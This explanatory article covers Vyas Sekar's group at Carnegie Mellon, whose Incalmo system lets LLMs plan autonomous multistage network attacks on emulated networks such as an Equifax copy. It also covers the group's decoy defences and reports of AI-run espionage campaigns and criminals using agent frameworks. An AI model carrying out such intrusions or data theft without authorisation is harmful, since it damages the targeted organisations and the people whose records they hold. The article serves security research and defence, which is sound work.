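# Vyas Sekar on LLM Agents and Multistage Network Attacks

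## Who is Vyas Sekar, and why did his group test language models on whole networks?

Vyas Sekar is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he holds the Tan Family chair in electrical and computer engineering and a courtesy appointment in computer science. His research spans the overlap between networking, computer systems and security. In 2025 he and five co-authors published a study of whether large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write code and choose actions, can break into a network of dozens of computers without human help. The models of the time mostly failed when they had to write every command themselves. They did far better with Incalmo, the group's own system, in which the model plans the broad steps and other software carries them out.

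Sekar came to Carnegie Mellon from the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and finished his doctorate in 2010. His faculty page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Vyas Sekar*, lists best-paper awards at three computing conferences and a 2016 Science of Security award from the US National Security Agency. He and his colleague Lujo Bauer direct the Future of Enterprise Security initiative at CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. Cisco joined the initiative as a founding sponsor. Sekar is also one of four founders of Rockfish Data, which generates synthetic data for organisations that cannot easily share real data. Since 2023 he has been chief scientist at Conviva, a data-analysis company that became known for its work in video streaming. In an interview with Conviva (2023) he said he wanted to learn how to build production systems "at Internet scale". The title of the paper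 he had just written with Conviva colleagues begins "Raising the Level of Abstraction". The paper is about streaming data, not hacking, but the same idea became the core of Incalmo.

### Who did what

Brian Singer, then a doctoral candidate, led the study, and Sekar and Bauer advised, according to Carnegie Mellon University's July 2025 press release, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Demonstrate That LLMs Can Autonomously Plan*. The AI company Anthropic supplied model credits and technical consultation. HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks* names the other three researchers: Lakshmi Adiga, an undergraduate; Meghna Jain, a master's student; and Keane Lucas of Anthropic. Lucas earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and served as a cyberspace operations officer in the US Air Force. InfoconDB's *Keane Lucas* lists him as a member of Anthropic's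 Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests the cybersecurity abilities of the company's models.

An Anthropic employee co-wrote the paper, which tested Anthropic's models among others. This is a possible conflict of interest, though the finding that those models can help attack companies does not obviously promote them.

The division of labour also makes it harder to tell what Sekar himself thinks. The quotations in the university's release and in HSToday are all Singer's, and the paper has six authors. The closest source to Sekar's own view on the subject is a short article for Carnegie Mellon University that he and Bauer both signed.

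### What it takes to cross a network

An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it outputs an action, receives the result, and outputs the next action. With a command line and a goal, it can try to break into a computer, or host. The Carnegie Mellon group wanted to know whether an agent could carry out a multistage attack, which passes through several hosts to reach its target.

The group's usual example is the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), a related paper that Bauer and Sekar co-wrote, divides the breach into three stages. The attackers got in through a publicly documented vulnerability in Equifax's public web servers. On a web server they found an unencrypted file of credentials for databases elsewhere in the network. They then used those credentials to reach the databases and copy the data out.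 Security people call the move from one compromised host to another "lateral movement" and the unauthorised copying "exfiltration". The attackers took an estimated 143 million records, and Equifax paid more than $500 million in legal penalties.

Those steps required the attackers to notice that a file on one machine gave access to others, and then to use that access. No step needed a clever new exploit.

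Organisations look for such paths in their own networks by hiring a red team, people (or software) who attack the network to find its weaknesses. Bauer and Sekar write that only big companies can afford human red teams, and perhaps only once or twice a year. They also write that existing defences are designed for human attackers, with staff setting the access rules by hand and responding at human pace. If software can run an attack from end to end, defenders need to find that out early, and they need something to practise against.

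The group had already been building simulated attackers. Its Perry framework tests decoys, such as fake hosts and fake passwords, against them in emulated networks (virtual copies with real operating systems and services). With existing tools, a researcher had to write detailed code for each scan and break-in, then rewrite much of it for the next network. Perry accepts instructions such as "infect this host" and works out the details, which cut the code needed for an attacker by a factor of 17 to 27. Carnegie Mellon's release says the LLM study grew out of this kind of tool-building, and notes the irony that abstractions meant for human programmers also made the job easier for LLMs.

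### Why hacking puzzles did not settle the matter

By 2025 LLMs had a decent record at capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. AI companies and government institutes used these challenges to gauge what a new model could do. But the puzzles usually involve one machine, and success on one machine might not carry over to fifty, for several reasons.

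One difference is visibility. A capture-the-flag player knows where the target is, but an intruder outside a company network sees only the hosts that face the internet, and can see the databases only after capturing a machine that can reach them. The agent has to keep updating its map of the network and remember that the same scan can return different results when run from different places.

An early error also affects more steps in a network attack than in a puzzle on a single host. If an agent misreads the result of its first scan, it may never learn that a way in exists, and then every later step fails.

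The third reason has to do with the puzzles themselves. Many have published solutions, and the group suspected that some of the models' success came from having seen those solutions in training. Its own networks were new, so the models could not have memorised them. (This advantage fades once the networks are public, as the group acknowledged.)

A model that is good at puzzles might still succeed on a network. According to *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), the original evaluation of PentestGPT, an early LLM assistant for penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), found that models could handle particular subtasks, such as operating tools and interpreting their output. Someone had to test whether models could combine these subtasks into an attack.

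### The 2025 test of existing systems

The group set up ten emulated networks of 25 to 50 hosts. One reproduced the Equifax network from public reports, with two vulnerable web servers and 48 databases of invented consumer records. Another drew on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the American fuel company, and the attacker's goal was to gain control of 15 critical hosts. Some followed common office layouts. The rest were more schematic, such as a chain of 25 hosts in which each held the credentials for another. Nobody defended the networks, and each had at least one working path to its critical assets, the machines or data that the attacker was meant to reach.

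The researchers ran existing attack systems on these networks, with five trials per network, or three for PentestGPT, which in its original form relies on a person working alongside it. They also tested the attack agent from CyberSecEval 3, Meta's suite of security evaluations, and ExpertPromptShell, a set-up in which the model works directly at a command line under expert-written instructions. For comparison, they included Caldera, a tool from the research organisation MITRE that automates attacks without an LLM. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both among the strongest available at the time.

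The bar for success was low, since an intruder only had to obtain one critical asset in one trial. No other system, including Caldera, did better than ExpertPromptShell. With the larger models, it succeeded on two of the ten networks, but it did not capture every critical asset on any of them. On the copy of the Equifax network, which had 48 databases, Sonnet 4 stole only one file.

Six older models had done worse in an earlier round of the study. According to Anthropic, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 exfiltrated anything without Incalmo, taking one file from the chain network. Across the ten networks, the models reached between 1% and 30% of the intermediate stages the researchers had mapped. The later result was better, so models may be improving slowly from one generation to the next, but the prompts and systems also differed, and two networks is a small number to infer a trend from.

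These results cover the models of 2024 and 2025 and the software around them, and the field has changed since. For instance, PentestGPT now has an autonomous version, which *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) tested on targets that included a five-host corporate network.

### How the systems failed

The more useful part of the test is probably the post-mortem. The group identified four patterns, and put numbers on two of them.

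For this count, the researchers wrote their own solution to each network, listing the tasks an intruder must complete to reach every critical asset and the commands for each task. The Equifax copy takes 246 tasks, or about five per database. The researchers then compared the models' actions with these solutions. They classed an action as irrelevant if the solution never used that tool or that host, and checked these cases by hand in case a model had found a route they had missed. They classed a relevant action as wrongly executed if it had incorrect settings or a syntax error.

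This takes a lot of manual work, so the detailed count covers only the strongest competing system, ExpertPromptShell, on the two networks where it performed best, the Equifax copy and the chain.

Even there, between 47% and 90% of actions were irrelevant. Models tried to guess passwords on networks where guessing could not work, searched for misconfigured files that did not exist, or attacked services with no flaw. An earlier version of the analysis, on older models, gave 28% to 81%.

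The label "irrelevant" is a little harsh, because the researchers knew the solution and the model had to look for it. A competent human tester on an unfamiliar network also tries approaches that fail. A minimal solution written in hindsight leaves out all exploration, so some "irrelevant" actions are unavoidable. Without the same count for human testers, it is hard to say how bad 47% is, but 90% is too high to excuse as exploration.

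Wrongly executed actions made up between 6% and 41% (9% to 32% in the earlier version). The typical error was more damaging than these percentages suggest. A model would choose a sensible step, such as scanning a server for vulnerabilities, but get the settings wrong. The scan would then finish without an error message and report no vulnerabilities, leaving the model with false information about the network and no prompt to check it.

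In the earlier version, 235 of the models' commands were both relevant and correct, and 229 of those were scans that located hosts. The models could find out which machines existed, but they got little further with the attack.

The third pattern was that the existing systems were bad at keeping control of machines they had captured. An intruder who has taken over a web server needs to maintain a working connection to it, because the next step starts from there. This is rarely necessary in puzzles on a single host, but an attack on a network involves more connections to keep track of at every stage.

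The last was too much detail in the model's working memory. An LLM can attend to only so much text at once, and an agent at a command line fills that space with pages of scan results and failed attempts, of which one line may matter. The longer the attack runs, the more the agent has to keep track of. *Big Enough to Break Out* reports a similar problem in the original PentestGPT evaluation, where loss of session context was the most frequent cause of failed trials.

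Singer, Sekar and their co-authors attributed these failures to the interface. They thought the models had to handle every low-level detail of an attack through an interface where small mistakes had serious consequences, and would do better if they could give higher-level commands. The wrongly executed commands and lost connections fit that explanation well, because ordinary software can execute commands and maintain connections. The irrelevant actions fit it less well, because a model that doesn't know where to go next may be a poor planner, and a better interface wouldn't improve its plans. The failure counts weren't enough to show which explanation was right, so the group had to change the interface, keep the same models, and run the attacks again.

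## How does Incalmo work, and how much did high-level planning help?

The group's case for Incalmo, its new interface, starts with the problems models have at a command line, where they can type almost anything and each command has its own settings. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that the huge choice of commands leads models to try irrelevant ones. It also forces a model to decide what to do and how to do it at the same time, so a wrong setting can ruin a sensible plan.

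The researchers made the argument more precise with an attack graph, a standard way to map the routes through a network. They write it as G = (S, A, S₀, S_g). S is the set of states an attacker can be in, such as "controls the first web server", and A is the set of actions that lead from one state to another. S₀ contains the starting states, and S_g contains the goal states. An attack fully succeeds if its path passes through every state in S_g. The graph for the Equifax copy has 48 goal states, one for each database.

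Each action in the graph is a sequence of commands, and each command has to run on the right host with the right settings. Incalmo lets the model choose actions instead of the individual commands it had to choose in existing systems.

### The planner and its task agents

In Incalmo, an LLM acts as the planner, and separate components called task agents turn its orders into commands. The planner writes a few lines of code to order a task or request information. Incalmo runs the code and returns the result. If the code contains a mistake, it returns the error message so the planner can try again.

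The planner can order only five kinds of task, which the group based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour.

| High-level task | What the task agent does |
|---|---|
| Scan a network | Finds hosts and checks them for vulnerable services |
| Move to another host | Looks up possible ways into the target and tries one that fits |
| Gain higher privileges | Uses a flaw on a captured host to get administrator rights |
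| Find information | Searches the usual places on a captured host for data and credentials |
| Exfiltrate data | Works out the shortest route back to the attacker's machine and copies the data along it |

In the standard set-up, the task agents are ordinary software. The planner can order a move to a host without specifying which flaw to exploit, because the agent looks up the flaw and picks a matching exploit from a library. The researchers wrote this library by hand. It contained five exploits in an early version of the paper and nine in a later one, enough to cover the vulnerabilities in their test networks. If the library covers none of a host's flaws, the task fails.

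Three services support the planner and the agents. One is a record of the hosts, services and credentials found so far in the network, updated after every task. The planner can query it and get a short list instead of pages of scan results.

The second service maps possible attack paths. Earlier tools of this kind were mostly for defenders, who can supply the full layout of their network in advance. Incalmo has only what the attacker has discovered, so it repeats the search as new information comes in. The search tries every combination, which is fast enough for networks of a few hundred hosts.

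The third part keeps control of captured machines and passes commands to them. The group took it from Caldera, the MITRE tool in the earlier comparison.

The planner starts with little more than instructions that explain Incalmo, set the goal of reaching critical hosts and copying out critical data, and give the range of addresses that faces the internet. Only the address range changes from one network to the next.

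### The Equifax re-creation

The real Equifax breach began with a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, a federal security team published a warning about the flaw in March 2017. Two days later, someone scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it in the online portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. In May, attackers used the portal to search the databases behind it. They found credentials there that let them reach 48 unrelated databases beyond the portal's 3. They ran about 9,000 queries and removed the data in small encrypted portions.

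This went on for about 76 days. Equifax had equipment to inspect such traffic, but an expired certificate let encrypted traffic through unchecked. The estimated number of people affected grew from 143 million to 148 million, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises an investigation by the committee's Republican staff. The staff called the breach "entirely preventable".

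The group's 50-host copy puts the 48 databases on a separate network from the two web servers. One web server, chosen at random, holds a plain-text file with credentials for all the databases.

The copy is simpler than the original in at least two ways. In GAO's account, the attackers reached a data repository through the portal and found the credentials there, while in the copy the credentials are on the web server itself. The intruder in the copy also only has to find and copy a file from each database, with no equivalent of the 9,000 queries. The exercise therefore tests whether a planner can get from the web server to the credentials and then to the databases. It provides little evidence about whether a planner can find valuable records inside a large, messy database.

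Singer and colleagues describe in detail one run with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the planner. The model's first command was to gain higher privileges on its own attack machine, which it already fully controlled.

The mistake only delayed the attack. The planner checked which hosts it had access to, ordered a scan of the outward-facing addresses, and found the two web servers. It ordered a move to one of them and a search there, which turned up the 48 sets of credentials. It used one of these to move to a database, searched it, and copied out the data. It then did the same with the other 47. The whole attack took 54 minutes, including several other unnecessary actions at the end.

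The quick recovery is probably partly due to Incalmo's record of the network. Unlike a misconfigured command-line scan, a pointless instruction in Incalmo doesn't change the record, so the planner can continue with accurate information.

Comparing 54 minutes with 76 days doesn't mean much, because the real attackers spent effort on hiding and there was nobody to hide from in the copy.

Some of the published figures also conflict. Singer and colleagues list 48 databases in the Equifax copy when describing the network, but 25 elsewhere. The right number is almost certainly 48, since 48 databases and two web servers make 50 hosts. Several of the other networks do have 25 databases, so the error may have come from copying. The reported run times for successful attacks also differ, from 12 to 54 minutes in one place and 14 to 70 in another. Either range is possible, since the earlier experiments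 had a limit of 75 minutes per trial.

### From 10 networks to 40

In the first round of experiments, models with Incalmo fully compromised 5 of the 10 networks and partly compromised another 4. On the Equifax copy, all six models stole at least some of the data, and four stole all of it. Those four reached more than 99% of the states in the attack graph, up from 0.8% without Incalmo.

Even with Incalmo, no model got anything on one of the office-style networks. An intruder had to scan once from outside to find the vulnerable web servers and again from inside to find the server that managed the databases. The models never completed the second scan and went after other targets. Incalmo's map of attack paths did not help because it did not show which parts of the network could reach which others.

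On the four partly compromised networks, models often took one asset and stopped, although querying the map would have shown them further routes. In another run, Anthropic's small Haiku 3.5 model broke into all 15 web servers twice before moving on to a database, which added 35 minutes.

These are planning errors. Incalmo had removed most opportunities to get a command wrong, but the models still sometimes failed to find a good next step. The interface therefore explains much, but not all, of the original failure.

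For the November 2025 version, the group expanded MHBench, its set of test networks, from 10 to 40. A program generated the 30 new networks to resemble those of small companies. Each has two to four subnetworks of 7 to 15 hosts, one of which faces the internet. The program placed critical assets on 30% of the hosts in the other subnetworks and added random vulnerabilities and misconfigurations along the routes to those assets. A separate check confirmed that each asset was reachable.

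With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. The best earlier system, with the same model, succeeded on 3.

This is a large difference, and holding the model constant makes it more convincing. It shows that Incalmo works on new arrangements of familiar flaws. The exploit library is designed to match the vulnerabilities in MHBench, so a planner that picks the right host can rely on a working exploit. Anthropic made the same point about the early version, for which the researchers had built some tools with the test scenarios in mind. An attack on real networks would need new tools.

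### What counts as success

The group used three metrics: success, which required reaching only one critical asset in one trial; the share of critical assets reached; and reliability, the number of trials out of five that reached at least one. The headline figure of 37 uses only the success metric. Results on the other two are more modest.

| Incalmo with Claude Sonnet 4 | Networks, out of 40 |
|---|---|
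| At least one asset in at least one trial | 37 |
| At least one asset in all five trials | 28 |
| At least half of the assets | 21 |
| Every asset | 9 |

In 16 of the 37 successes, then, Incalmo got less than half of what was there.

Singer and colleagues defend counting the best trial by arguing that a real attacker can rerun the system until it works once. That is reasonable for a criminal who needs one stolen database and runs no risk of detection. It fits defensive use less well, because a company that pays for a red-team exercise wants to know every route to its data, and a tool that stops after finding one leaves the others open.

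Models using Incalmo fully compromised 5 of 10 networks in the earlier version and 9 of 40 in the later one, but we can't tell from these figures whether Incalmo got better or worse. In the earlier version, a network counted as fully compromised if any of six models managed it in any of five trials, so each network had 30 chances to be compromised. The later figure comes from a single model with five trials per network, and the networks had changed too.

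Running the planner cost at most about $15 per attack, and nothing with one of Google's small models, which stayed within the company's free allowance. The group spent around $3,000 on model credits in all. These figures exclude the work of writing Incalmo's roughly 8,000 lines of code, which an attacker or a security team would have to do only once.

### Taking Incalmo apart

Incalmo changed several things at once, so the scores alone cannot show which changes mattered. The group therefore ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and measure the effect. They ran all of these in the earlier rounds with 10 networks.

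The most informative test removed the five high-level tasks. The planner instead got 19 prewritten lower-level actions, such as reading a file or using a particular exploit. These actions mirror the ones the task agents use. The planner still had the record of the network and the map of attack paths. None of the nine models reached a critical asset on any network. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse than it had with an ordinary command line, where it had taken something from the chain network.

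The 19 ready-made actions didn't help at all. This is strong evidence that the level at which a model plans makes a difference, because the actions should have fixed much of the problem if badly written commands were its only cause.

A high-level task in Incalmo combines a series of small steps with decisions about how to carry them out, such as which exploit suits a host or which route the stolen data should take. When the five tasks were removed, the model had to make those decisions itself. "Abstraction" in this study therefore means both that the model plans in larger units and that the researchers had already made the tactical choices in code. The ablation removed both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

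Hiding the record and the map from the planner reduced performance less. The task agents could still use both, and models reached at least one asset, or all of them, on one to five fewer networks. Performance fell sharply for OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, which had some success on only two networks.

Singer and colleagues also compared small models using Incalmo with large models working without it. The small models took every critical asset on 5 of the 10 networks, while the large models did so on none. On the chain network, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo stole all 25 files, while the larger Sonnet 3.5 without Incalmo stole one. They conclude that abstraction and the supporting services matter more than model size. That is true of the models they compared, which came in pairs from the same companies and mostly from the same generation, but it doesn't show that a much stronger model would need Incalmo.

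The last ablation fits the abstraction argument least well. The group kept the five high-level tasks but had LLMs do the task agents' work, with Sonnet 3.5 both planning and executing. An LLM agent told to move to another host had to write its own exploit code. The researchers tried this on three networks, the Equifax and Colonial Pipeline copies and one of the star-shaped layouts. With LLMs replacing all the task agents, the system obtained no critical assets on any of the three.

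The system did better when only one of its agents was an LLM. With an LLM in charge of moving between hosts and ordinary software doing the rest, it got at least one asset on all three networks. So Sonnet 3.5 could do several of the jobs some of the time, but an attack needs them to work in sequence. Reaching the first database in the Equifax copy takes six tasks (a scan, two moves, two searches and an exfiltration). If each worked four times in five, all six would work about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The real odds would be better than that, but only if the planner can tell when a task has failed and repeat it.

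This was a small test, with one model from 2024 and a limit of ten interactions per task. The researchers kept it small because a trial could cost up to $30. Still, the system had the same planner and the same five tasks as the successful one, and differed mainly in lacking dependable execution.

Attacks achieved nothing when the LLM had Incalmo's ready-made low-level actions but no high-level tasks, or when an LLM had to carry out all of the high-level tasks. The study supports the claim that the models of 2024 and 2025 could direct an attack across dozens of hosts if dependable, purpose-built software did the detailed work. It does not support the stronger claim that high-level planning alone was enough.

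It is harder to say how much the LLM itself contributed, because none of these ablations replaced the planner. A simple program could call the same five tasks in a fixed loop, scanning, moving to every reachable host, searching each one and copying out what it finds. On the Equifax copy, where the same few steps repeat 48 times, such a program might do quite well, and it would be less likely than the LLM to stop after the first database. The group's Perry framework already ran scripted attackers on similar high-level instructions, so the comparison would not have taken much work.

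## What does Sekar conclude about AI-enabled attacks and defense?

Sekar's public comments on AI-run attacks under his own name are limited to a television interview, a few press quotations and the essay he signed with Bauer. The group's joint paper contains the fullest defence of building and releasing Incalmo.

### What Sekar has said himself

CBS News' Pittsburgh station ran the interview, *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026), in September. Leaders of several AI companies had called for a global slowdown and government oversight because they feared AI could destroy humanity. The station asked a Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in AI security about the real risks. CBS's description doesn't name the professor, but Carnegie Mellon University lists the interview among Sekar's media appearances. According to the headline, he thinks the risk of AI going rogue is "very real"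 but dire warnings are misplaced.

Only the first half of that is a quotation; "misplaced" is CBS's paraphrase. Neither the headline nor the description gives his reasons or identifies the warnings he meant. The interview suggests that he takes misbehaving AI seriously without sharing the most extreme fears, but it's weak evidence for anything more detailed.

That month, Sekar also said that AI capabilities that "seemed experimental even a year ago" were becoming practical, and that security researchers had to move just as fast to understand both the risks and the opportunities for defence. CyLab (2026) quoted him when it announced that Amazon would sponsor the Cyber Autonomy Initiative, a research programme on AI-run attack and defence that he and Bauer direct.

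In an earlier remark to the Wall Street Journal, reproduced on his university page, Sekar said that companies need data for AI and analytics, but that every piece of it is "also a toxic asset" because a breach can be very expensive. He was talking about breaches in general, but the point applies equally to an AI intruder, which can't steal records that a company never kept.

Sekar's work on the power grid probably gives the best idea of how he judges threats. *Shedding Light on Inconsistencies in Grid Cybersecurity* (Singer, Pandey and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, surveyed 18 grid experts and found that they disagreed about several well-studied threats, including an attack that would use hacked household appliances to disrupt the electricity supply. The experts differed on which attacks were likely and how much damage they would cause.

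Sekar told the Philadelphia Business Journal that he blamed such disagreements on ad hoc simulations and errors in data sets. He asked for standard public toolkits and data sets so that different researchers could check the same claim. In *Securing the Grid*, Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar similarly call for rigorous modelling, with threat models that match what attackers can realistically do. This could mean taking some threats more seriously and others less. MHBench, the group's set of test networks, applies much the same idea to AI attackers.

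Bauer and Sekar's essay, published by Carnegie Mellon University, makes the most extensive policy recommendations. They argue that AI helps people build and deploy software much faster than anyone can secure it, while energy, water, transport and health services come to depend on that software. They want the United States to adopt a national research strategy for autonomous cyber defence and to fund work on what the strongest models can and can't do as attackers. They also ask for realistic test networks and partnerships with industry and government that include closed-door evaluations.

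They ask for investment in defence, including the kind of research their own laboratory does. None of their requests would restrict AI models or the publication of attack tools.

### The case for releasing an attack tool

The argument for Incalmo as a public good begins with the price of human red teams, which Bauer and Sekar write that only big companies can afford. HSToday quotes Singer saying this in almost the same words, so the wording may be the group's and not Sekar's own. Singer also said that AI could run such tests constantly and "level the playing field for smaller organizations".

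*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses Equifax as an example of what a company could gain from red teaming. A red team might have caught the lapse in traffic monitoring and shown how the company's separate weaknesses combined into one path to the databases. A company with hundreds of known flaws can't fix them all at once, and a demonstrated attack shows which ones to fix first.

The six authors acknowledge that Incalmo is dual-use, meaning attackers could use it too. They believe it will help defenders more than attackers, as they say many earlier dual-use technologies have. One of their examples is fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Both criminals and the software's maintainers can look for bugs this way.

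The comparison with fuzzing is imperfect because a software maker that finds a bug can issue one patch to all its customers, while a company that runs Incalmo learns about its own network and has to do its own repairs. A small organisation that can't afford a red team may also have no one to act on the findings.

Incalmo also favours the defender in that it uses only known vulnerabilities and does nothing to evade detection. Being detected matters little to a company testing itself with permission, but a great deal to an intruder on a monitored network. The paper lists evasion as future work, though, and describes how new task agents could handle zero-days, flaws that defenders don't yet know about. Both additions would make tests more realistic and the tool more useful to criminals.

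The authors acknowledge that criminals could use Incalmo to attack companies, and that autonomous attack tools make attacks easier for bad actors. Misuse could damage model providers' reputations, and new regulation could reduce their profits. The authors went ahead because they believed the benefits outweighed the harms, though they do not try to measure either. They point out that developers of earlier attack tools made the same choice.

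Sekar and his colleagues published the code for Incalmo and MHBench so that defenders could use it and other researchers could check the results. They also shared their findings with leading model providers so the providers could monitor for such attacks and add safeguards if they wished.

Such safeguards can work. One in OpenAI's developer interface stopped the "o" series and GPT-5 from carrying out attacks, so the group couldn't test those models. But a provider's safeguards don't help much if an attacker can download a capable model and run it privately. That was less of a worry in the group's 2025 experiments, where DeepSeek and Llama 3 failed to follow instructions or run commands correctly, and only closed models gave meaningful results. Open models' weakness probably offers less protection now. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that both American and Chinese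 models have meaningful offensive abilities and that the rest of the field is closing the gap quickly.

### What real attackers have done

The obvious objection is that attackers also get cheaper and faster tools, and by late 2026 this was already happening. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. Booz Allen, a consultancy that does cyber work for the US government, describes it as the first such campaign on a large scale. It adds that suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026.

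In October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described real intruders using agentic frameworks, software in which LLM agents carry out much of an attack. These frameworks were built for penetration testing, the same authorised use that the Carnegie Mellon group intends for Incalmo. One of them, ARTEX, is an open-source system in which several agents work together. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), it was released in July 2026, and spies and profit-seeking criminals were both using it by late August.

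The espionage campaign supports the authors' point that attackers already use LLMs, so withholding Incalmo would not have kept the technique from them. ARTEX complicates their case for releasing it, because its developers published an attack framework openly and criminals adopted it within about two months. ARTEX is a separate project, however, and neither case is evidence that anyone has misused Incalmo.

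That still doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Intrusions attract investigators and press coverage, but a company that uses one of these tools to find and fix a weakness has no reason to announce it. A fair comparison would need a count of those fixes, and there doesn't seem to be one.

Timing also complicates the historical argument, because a technology can help defenders more in the long run and still help attackers first. In interviews for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos warned that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them, and they expected attackers to have the advantage for about two years. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is more hopeful about what defenders can do with AI now, but also describes the time to act as limited.

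If repair is the bottleneck, cheaper red teaming mostly adds to a list of problems that is already too long. Incalmo would help only insofar as it shows which repairs matter most, and its developers have tested whether it finds attack paths, not whether companies then close them.

### Decoys and AI defenders

The group's main work on defence is Perry, a framework for testing decoys. In Singer and colleagues' 2025 paper on Perry, one of the attackers was an LLM, Claude Sonnet 3.7, using ordinary commands. It stole data in 2 of 10 runs on a network without decoys. It stole nothing in all 10 runs against each of the three decoy defences, where it directed about 90% of its commands at the decoys.

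The theft figures alone are weak evidence, because the attacker usually failed even without decoys. If decoys made no difference, both successful thefts would still fall in the 10 undefended runs out of 40 about 6% of the time. The 90% figure is more persuasive because it shows how the decoys worked. The model couldn't tell fake hosts from real ones and used up its effort on the wrong targets.

Scripted attackers were harder to stop. One defence combined decoy hosts, credentials that led to them, and fake data. It delayed a script that imitated the Equifax attackers by 49%, but one with prior knowledge of the network by only about 2.5%. In most cases the scripts were fast enough to explore every path, including the decoys, and still reach the real data.

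Defences that reacted to intruders did much better. In one design, software restored any machine that had interacted with a decoy, which removed the intruder from it. Close monitoring also helped. A script that followed each path as far as it would go stole 86% of the data in the Equifax copy despite the decoys. It stole 3% when the defenders also monitored the low-level requests that programs make to the operating system, which can reveal an intruder touching a decoy. On the Colonial Pipeline copy, the same monitoring reduced the script's success from 100% to 60%.

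The placement of the decoys also mattered. In another test on the Colonial Pipeline copy, the defenders leaked a false map of the network and concentrated decoys around the most critical section, leaving less important hosts exposed. This slowed the script with prior knowledge by a factor of 3.2.

Bauer and Sekar summarise the group's defence research in their essay by saying that well-deployed deception can slow down and help defeat "most of these AI-driven attackers". They write this just after describing AI red teams that complete complex attacks in minutes, which sounds like Incalmo. But the evidence for deception against a system like Incalmo is indirect, because the Perry experiment used a plain LLM at a command line and the published tests of Incalmo had no defenders. Incalmo's task agents are ordinary software, so it may behave more like the fast scripts, which static decoys mostly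 delayed. Or it might waste time on fake hosts, since an LLM still chooses the targets.

Singer and colleagues acknowledge that Perry can test only attacks that somebody has specified, so it can't show how a defence would fare against an unknown flaw or an unexpected strategy. They also estimate that repeating their experiments on a network of 10,000 hosts would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

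A decoy system follows rules that a person wrote, whereas an AI defender would investigate and respond by itself. The university's July 2025 press release announced that the team was studying such defenders, and quoted Singer on "an era of AI versus AI". The group doesn't appear to have published a study of one by December 2026. Other researchers have started to build on Perry for this purpose. *PocketAgents* (2026) presents a library of LLM-based defence agents, each of which examines limited evidence and proposes a specific response. The paper attributes much of the difficulty to deciding when a model's suspicion is good enough to justify action. A defender that cuts off the wrong machine can itself cause an outage.

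As part of their new initiative, Sekar and Bauer plan to create a Cyber Autonomy Arena, an open platform where researchers can run complete attack and defence systems against each other. CyLab describes it as vendor-neutral, although Amazon, a founding sponsor, sells cloud and security services and will take part in the initiative's technical advisory work. An obvious early match would be Incalmo against Perry's reactive defences, since the group has already built both.

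## How was the study received, and do its findings still hold?

Trade publications covered the study in the summer of 2025. Their articles differ mainly in how early they mention that the attacks took place on undefended copies of networks.

Campus Technology's *Research* was probably the most faithful, because it began with the models' failures. It described LLMs as "still far from executing real-world cyber attacks" without an extra layer of software. It also reported one of the better unaided results from any version of the study, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 took 11 of 25 files using a specially written prompt. Its quotations are less reliable. It quotes the authors as writing that their result "runs counter to the prevailing wisdom" about model size, but the November 2025 paper makes that point in different words. The quoted sentence may come from an earlier draft.

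CIO Dive opened with the strong claim that LLMs can carry out sophisticated attacks without human help, but Singer also described the study's limits to its reporter by email. He wrote that it was "unclear how well Incalmo generalizes to other networks" and that he didn't know how modern defenses would hold up. His biggest concern was how quickly and cheaply someone could launch such an attack, since many defenses rely on human operators.

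HSToday overstated the evidence the most. In its first sentence, it placed the attacks "in real-world enterprise environments". Later in the article, it explains that the team had recreated a network and quotes Singer's warning that the system "only works under specific conditions".

TechRadar's *AI LLMs are now so clever that they can independently plan* reported that AI had replicated the Equifax breach "without a single human command". This is accurate for the attack itself, but people had written the exploits and the software that ran them. The writer called the risks "not just hypothetical" and suggested that such agents might test even the best antivirus software, though the study included no defensive software. The article includes Singer's caveat near the end.

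HSToday and CIO Dive both wrote that a mix of LLM and non-LLM agents did the detailed work. In the study's main results, ordinary software did all of that work, so readers of either article could easily give the models too much credit.

HSToday also slightly changed the meaning of Singer's phrase "AI versus AI" by applying it to the team's planned experiments with LLM defenders rather than to the era he expected.

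### Objections to the study

The main objections to the study come from its own researchers. Independent criticism is scarce, perhaps because few outsiders have had comparable networks to test. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, uses Incalmo's networks as its representative example of a multi-host benchmark and notes that such networks are expensive to build and maintain. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of how LLMs can plan attacks for defense exercises, found only one multi-host benchmark, MHBench, which wasn't yet public at the time of the AEGIS tests.

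The lack of defenders is probably the study's most serious limitation. Anthropic acknowledges that it made the networks easier to compromise. Singer and colleagues respond that earlier evaluations of LLM attackers also left defenders out, and they describe their work as a first step. That explains the choice, but a company with a competent security team still can't tell from the study how worried it should be.

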